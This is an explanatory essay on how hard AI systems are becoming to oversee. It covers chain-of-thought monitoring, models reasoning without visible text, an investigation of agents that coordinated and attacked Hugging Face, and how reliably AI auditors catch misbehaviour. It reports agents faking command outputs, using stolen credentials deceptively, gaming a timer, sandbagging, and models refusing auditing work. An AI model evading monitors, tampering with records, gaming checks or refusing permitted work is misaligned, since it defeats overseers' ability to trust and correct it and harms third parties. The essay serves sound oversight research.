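A monitor much larger than the model it oversaw failed when it read that model's reasoning, while interrupting the reasoning to get an answer succeeded and took fairly little compute. With ten cut-off points and five answers at each, an overseer would have to generate 50 short answers per problem, using only the model under suspicion. A larger monitor is better at interpreting the text it has, but interrupting the model produces new evidence by showing what it would have answered at each earlier stage, and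 an overseer doesn't need much skill to interpret that.

However, the overseer must be able to stop and restart the model, which an outsider who sees only finished answers can't do. The overseer also needs a way to score every forced answer. This is available in training, but usually not when a company asks an agent for a business plan.

The loopholes in these experiments were also simple and artificial, and real ones may take more effort to exploit. The threshold will be too high if the original model already cheats. An honest model's score will look suspicious if it keeps writing long after it has found the answer. Wang and colleagues expect that if developers penalised high scores during training, a model would learn to cheat in a way that earns the reward only at the end of its reasoning.

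### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Both reading and interrupting work best on problems that the model can't solve without writing out its reasoning, and that set of problems is shrinking. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a December 2026 report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

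The institute asked models to solve mathematics problems without writing out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute had tested before was about six minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. These times estimate how hard the problems are for people, not how long the model takes.

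*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate estimate from September, supports the same conclusion. It used 37 sets of tasks, including mathematics, puzzles and programming, to estimate how long a person would need for tasks that the model has an even chance of getting right without writing out its reasoning. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra was between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. For the earlier GPT-5.5, it was three minutes. The researchers had previously predicted that models might pass seven minutes by 2028.

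That estimate is rough, as the researchers acknowledge. GPT-6 Astra got nearly everything right on ten of the sets, so they had too few hard tasks to find its limit. They added ten imaginary sets of very long tasks and assumed that it would fail all of them, which lowered their main figure from 2.5 hours to 19 minutes. The figure also varied greatly by subject. It was about 24 minutes for competition mathematics but only a minute and a half for sudoku. If the model has to be right 80% of the time instead of half the time, the overall figure drops to between one and two minutes.

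GPT-6 Astra can also do many steps in a row without writing them down. In one set of tasks, it made no mistakes on chains of up to ten lookups, where each result is used for the next lookup. The box swaps, where models of up to 14 billion parameters couldn't manage four steps without writing them down, are a different task. But Xin had said to watch accuracy without written steps, because models may start to rely less on the text once that accuracy rises.

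Even when a monitor has text to read, the text may reveal nothing about the model's reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored about 12 percentage points higher on competition mathematics when researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of the prompt. The extra tokens apparently gave the model room for more computation, but a monitor reading them would see only a list of numbers.

Some of the changes that make models harder to monitor through their reasoning are difficult for developers to avoid. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models get better at reasoning without writing it out when pre-training makes them better at predicting text, which is what developers want from pre-training. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. OpenAI expects this kind of monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

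Davies and Bearman mention press reports that GPT-6 Astra has a "looped" design that passes data through the same layers several times before the model writes the next token, which would let it take more steps in a row internally. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed these reports. An earlier AISI report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, found that experts disagree about whether designs that reason entirely in internal states will replace those that reason in text.

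### What the monitor has left to read

In these tests the researchers demanded an immediate answer. In ordinary use, GPT-6 Astra still writes out a chain of thought, and for longer tasks it presumably still has to. But for any problem it could have solved without writing, the monitor can no longer assume that the thinking happened in the text.

The steps in a stronger model's written reasoning can also be bigger. As a rough illustration, suppose a task would take a person ten hours, and a model writes something down only when it reaches the limit of what it can do internally. If that limit is equivalent to six minutes of the person's work, the model has to write at least 100 intermediate results, but if it is 40 minutes, 15 are enough. A weaker monitor then has fewer results to examine, and checking one may mean redoing work that would take a strong student 40 minutes. This hardly matters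 for a mathematical proof, since a proof assistant can check the result however the model found it, but it does matter for questions about a model's aims, because the same harmless-looking action can come from a good plan or a bad one.

Readers of the September estimate disagreed about how serious this is. One thought that even four minutes of hidden planning would be enough for a model to consider whether it wanted to escape and which innocent-looking actions would help, and that it could do this repeatedly during a long task. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes is too short for real long-term planning, so a competent company could still monitor such a model, but found the trend extremely concerning. Both assume that skill at mathematics and puzzles is some evidence of skill at planning, which these tests didn't measure.

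The same set of tests gives some idea of how useful the reasoning text is to a monitor. In one test, models acting as monitors had to detect sabotage, with false alarms limited to 1.5%.

| Monitor | Sabotage caught from actions alone | Sabotage caught from actions and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 54% | 99% |

GPT-6 Astra is a much stronger model than the other monitor, but it was no better at monitoring. Both did more than 40 percentage points worse when they couldn't read the monitored model's reasoning. They had to give their verdicts without writing out any reasoning of their own, so they might do better if they could reason first.

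Davies and Bearman call the advantage from reading the reasoning "uplift", and want developers to publish it for each new model. They also want qualified outsiders to have access to the raw text, because they can't repeat a developer's measurements without it. They checked the disclosures of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind against their list and found that no company had reported every item, though each item had been reported by at least one of the three.

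If a model stops writing down some of its reasoning, the monitor has less information, and giving it more reading time or using a larger model as the monitor can't recover what is missing. The overseer has to get its evidence elsewhere, for example from the model's actions or its internal activations. People who read an agent's logs after an incident have the same problem.

Cutting the reasoning short would also become a less useful way to detect cheating. The method identifies cheating by how early a model can earn the reward, but a model that can solve the problem without writing out its reasoning earns it just as early by honest means. Wang and colleagues saw a mild form of this with multiple-choice questions and short logic puzzles, where their models relied less on the written reasoning. The method could fail to distinguish honest answers from cheating on such problems.

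## An investigation of 1,300 agent transcripts

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later let three outside researchers study the agents' transcripts, including their raw chains of thought, over six days on its premises. The researchers had nearly all the relevant evidence but could read only a tiny part of it themselves.

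Two of the three investigators work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers what the agents did and how much the investigators trust their own account.

### How long it would take to read

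The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. Most entries were fragments of files, and the entries together made up more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI withheld some figures on length, but many transcripts were millions of tokens long.

Suppose the average transcript has three million tokens, a token is three quarters of a word, and a person reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year. The transcripts then contain about 2.9 billion words, which would take one person 195,000 hours, or nearly 98 years, to read. If the average is only one million tokens, reading them would still take more than 32 years.

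Reading the transcripts would take longer in practice, because the agents wrote in shorthand. In one message, an agent asked for a way to "bind" a "forge" to something, and the investigators still don't know what that means.

A model can read far faster. By the last visit, OpenAI let the investigators process up to 400 million tokens a minute, enough to read all the transcripts once in about ten minutes on the same assumptions. They used roughly $400,000 of model time, which OpenAI provided free.

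### Delegating the reading

The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which often managed further agents of their own. Much of the work consisted of twelve sweeps, each looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with transcripts:

1. The model read every transcript in pieces and listed the passages that seemed to show the behaviour, with an explanation and a rating from 1 to 5.
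2. An analysis agent read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the others, and looked up some of the surrounding text.
3. The agent wrote a report with its conclusions and the most striking examples.
4. The investigators read what they could of these reports and checked some passages against the transcripts.

The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The analysis was much shorter than the transcripts, but for several sweeps the investigators still didn't have time to read much of it.

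It also introduced errors. One agent left out a large amount of data when it made a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. A sweep for agents that had thought about alerting humans returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. (None of those agents went on to alert anybody.)

Some mistakes made the agents under investigation look better than they were. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face, under a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent that wrote this up didn't make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second agent to review the case, it suggested that the first write-up might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the plan.

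Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable person with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors. Their assistants read thousands of times faster than the investigators but had worse judgement, so the investigators had to oversee them too, with the same shortage of time.

### What they could check

Some of the assistants' work was easy to test because the right answer was available from another source. The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so the assistants estimated the times from clock times that appeared in the text. The investigators tested this method by hiding known times and comparing them with the estimates. In about 139,000 tests, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the known time and 99.8% were within five minutes. The method was less reliable where known times were sparse. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20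 actions, and the estimates agreed well with them.

On their second visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts. To test whether the set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random from the board, found that 15 concerned the attack, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They could match only three of the 15 to an agent. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale and estimated that the transcripts contained about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much fuller set. When the investigators sampled 100 messages again, an analysis agent traced 99 of them to an agent in the new set.

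Conclusions about motives, or about things that had not happened, were much harder to check. The sweeps found only rare and weak signs that the agents wanted to hide from people rather than from automated checks. But the investigators say they can't rule out stronger examples, especially if there were only a few. They also warn that the anecdotes their assistants selected may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated.

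The transcripts were not entirely reliable, because some agents had learned to make them show false results for commands. The first sweep for deception missed this. A later sweep designed to find it turned up at least 96 affected transcripts, about 7% of the total, but still missed some, including the transcript of the agent that had founded the message board.

All the false results the investigators found were small, obvious tests. More skilful tampering might leave no trace, but the investigators think that if agents had managed it, there would probably also be some cases of intermediate skill, and they saw none. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the same assistants having noticed such cases.

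GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it, and the rest ran on an internal OpenAI model that the investigators couldn't question. The investigators didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

The broad findings are more reliable. The figure of 700 attackers also came from a sweep, but a few dozen mistakes would hardly change the overall result, whereas a single mistake could make a claim that no agent did something wrong.

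### How reliably AI can audit AI

To measure how often an AI auditor is wrong, researchers need transcripts that people have already judged. METR's *MALT* (2025) contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them and found 1,014 harmless. The other 1,676 showed some behaviour of interest, such as reward hacking or sandbagging.

METR used language models as auditors, which scored each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs of misbehaviour. It assumed its staff could cope with false alarms on 5% of harmless transcripts. At that rate, the best auditors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

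One of the surprising misses involved an agent whose task was to make a program run faster. It instead changed the clock so that the scoring program measured only a thousandth of the time that had passed. The agent explained the trick in a code comment. The auditor scored the transcript 0 and wrote that the agent had not interfered with any timers.

A year later, in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the tests with two of the original auditors and three newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. They added a second dataset of risky actions agents had taken for real users. With the false alarm rate again at 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking in METR's transcripts but still only around 80% of the sandbagging. Two other recent models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to do the auditing.

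Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but don't look feasible where catching nearly every case is very important. To see why, suppose an auditor catches 90% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, and a company has 100,000 transcripts.

- If 5,000 are bad, the auditor flags 4,500 of them and 4,750 good ones, or 9.25% of the total. More than half of the flags are false alarms. But if the company knows the auditor's error rates, it can work backwards to the true share: (9.25 − 5)/(90 − 5) = 5%.
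- If 100 are bad, the auditor flags 90 of them and 4,995 good ones. Somebody has to read 5,085 transcripts to find those 90, and ten remain hidden. Working backwards no longer helps much either. If the false-alarm rate is really 5.1%, that adds about 100 flags, as many as there are bad transcripts.

The catch rates may also be too optimistic. METR got most of its sandbagging examples by telling a model to do badly and then editing the instruction out of its reasoning, and the sandbagging was often obvious. Real sandbagging may look just like the work of a weaker model. Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that some violations are visible only when an auditor compares several transcripts. An agent that fails only the tasks labelled as dangerous is suspicious, even though any one of those failures could mean that the task was hard.

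An investigation also requires more than sorting transcripts into good and bad. *How good are slop-vestigators* tested whether models could reproduce a human investigation of another agent message board, which was hidden on a German wiki. The researchers gave twelve models the logs and up to two hours to investigate. They scored each model mostly on how many of 38 findings from the human report it reproduced, and partly on its summary. Opus 5 had the highest average score, 51.5%, though an older model took over partway through some of its runs.

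More time usually helped. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29% with ten minutes, 39% with half an hour and 49% with two hours. But GPT-6 Astra, a newer model from the same company, averaged only 38% and did worse with two hours than with half an hour. One reason was that it chose poorly which discoveries to put in the report. So an overseer with more compute or a more capable assistant will not always learn more.

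People may not do much better on hard cases. According to *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), two AI auditors each at least partly identified 17 of 33 acts of sabotage, the same number as several human audits combined.

### What a random sample can show

An overseer who can't read everything can read a random sample carefully. Suppose she picks 100 of the 1,300 transcripts, judges each one correctly, and finds nothing wrong. If a share p of all transcripts were bad, the chance of this would be about

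(1 − p)¹⁰⁰.

For p = 3%, that is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. So she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of the 1,300 transcripts, or 39, are bad. (In general, the limit is close to 3 divided by the size of the sample.) An exact calculation, which accounts for her never picking the same transcript twice, shows that her clean sample is compatible with up to 36 bad transcripts.

How common a behaviour is matters a great deal, as two of METR's findings show. At least 96 transcripts contained false command results, while three to six agents considered alerting humans.

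| Transcripts with the behaviour, out of 1,300 | Chance that a random 100 include at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 6 | 38% |
| 36 | 95% |
| 96 | more than 99.9% |

A sample of 100 transcripts would almost certainly have included examples of the false command results, about seven on average. It would more likely than not have missed every agent that considered alerting anyone. The overseer would have to read 1,235 of the 1,300 transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing one particular transcript.

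This is good enough if the harm from a fault depends on how often it happens. A company may not mind sloppy code in up to 3% of an agent's work, but even one case in 1,300 of an agent giving a customer's passwords to a stranger may be too many.

A transcript of three million tokens takes 150 hours to read, so reading even a sample of 100 would take one person seven and a half years of full-time work. If the three investigators had each read for 12 hours a day over the six days, together they would have finished one transcript and less than half of another. This meant they could sample short messages but not whole transcripts.

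The calculation also assumes that the overseer recognizes every bad transcript she reads. If she notices only half of them, the limit rises from 36 to about 76. If she lacks the skill to recognize the signs of a fault, or an agent has removed them from the record, she can learn nothing about that fault from a clean sample of any size.

An AI auditor can help find rare faults by flagging transcripts for a person to read. The person can then discard the false alarms, as METR's investigators did with the ten supposed cases of agents that considered alerting humans. But reading the flagged transcripts doesn't show how many bad ones the auditor missed. To estimate that, somebody has to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts. Even if a sample of 100 is clean, about three dozen of the rest could still be bad.
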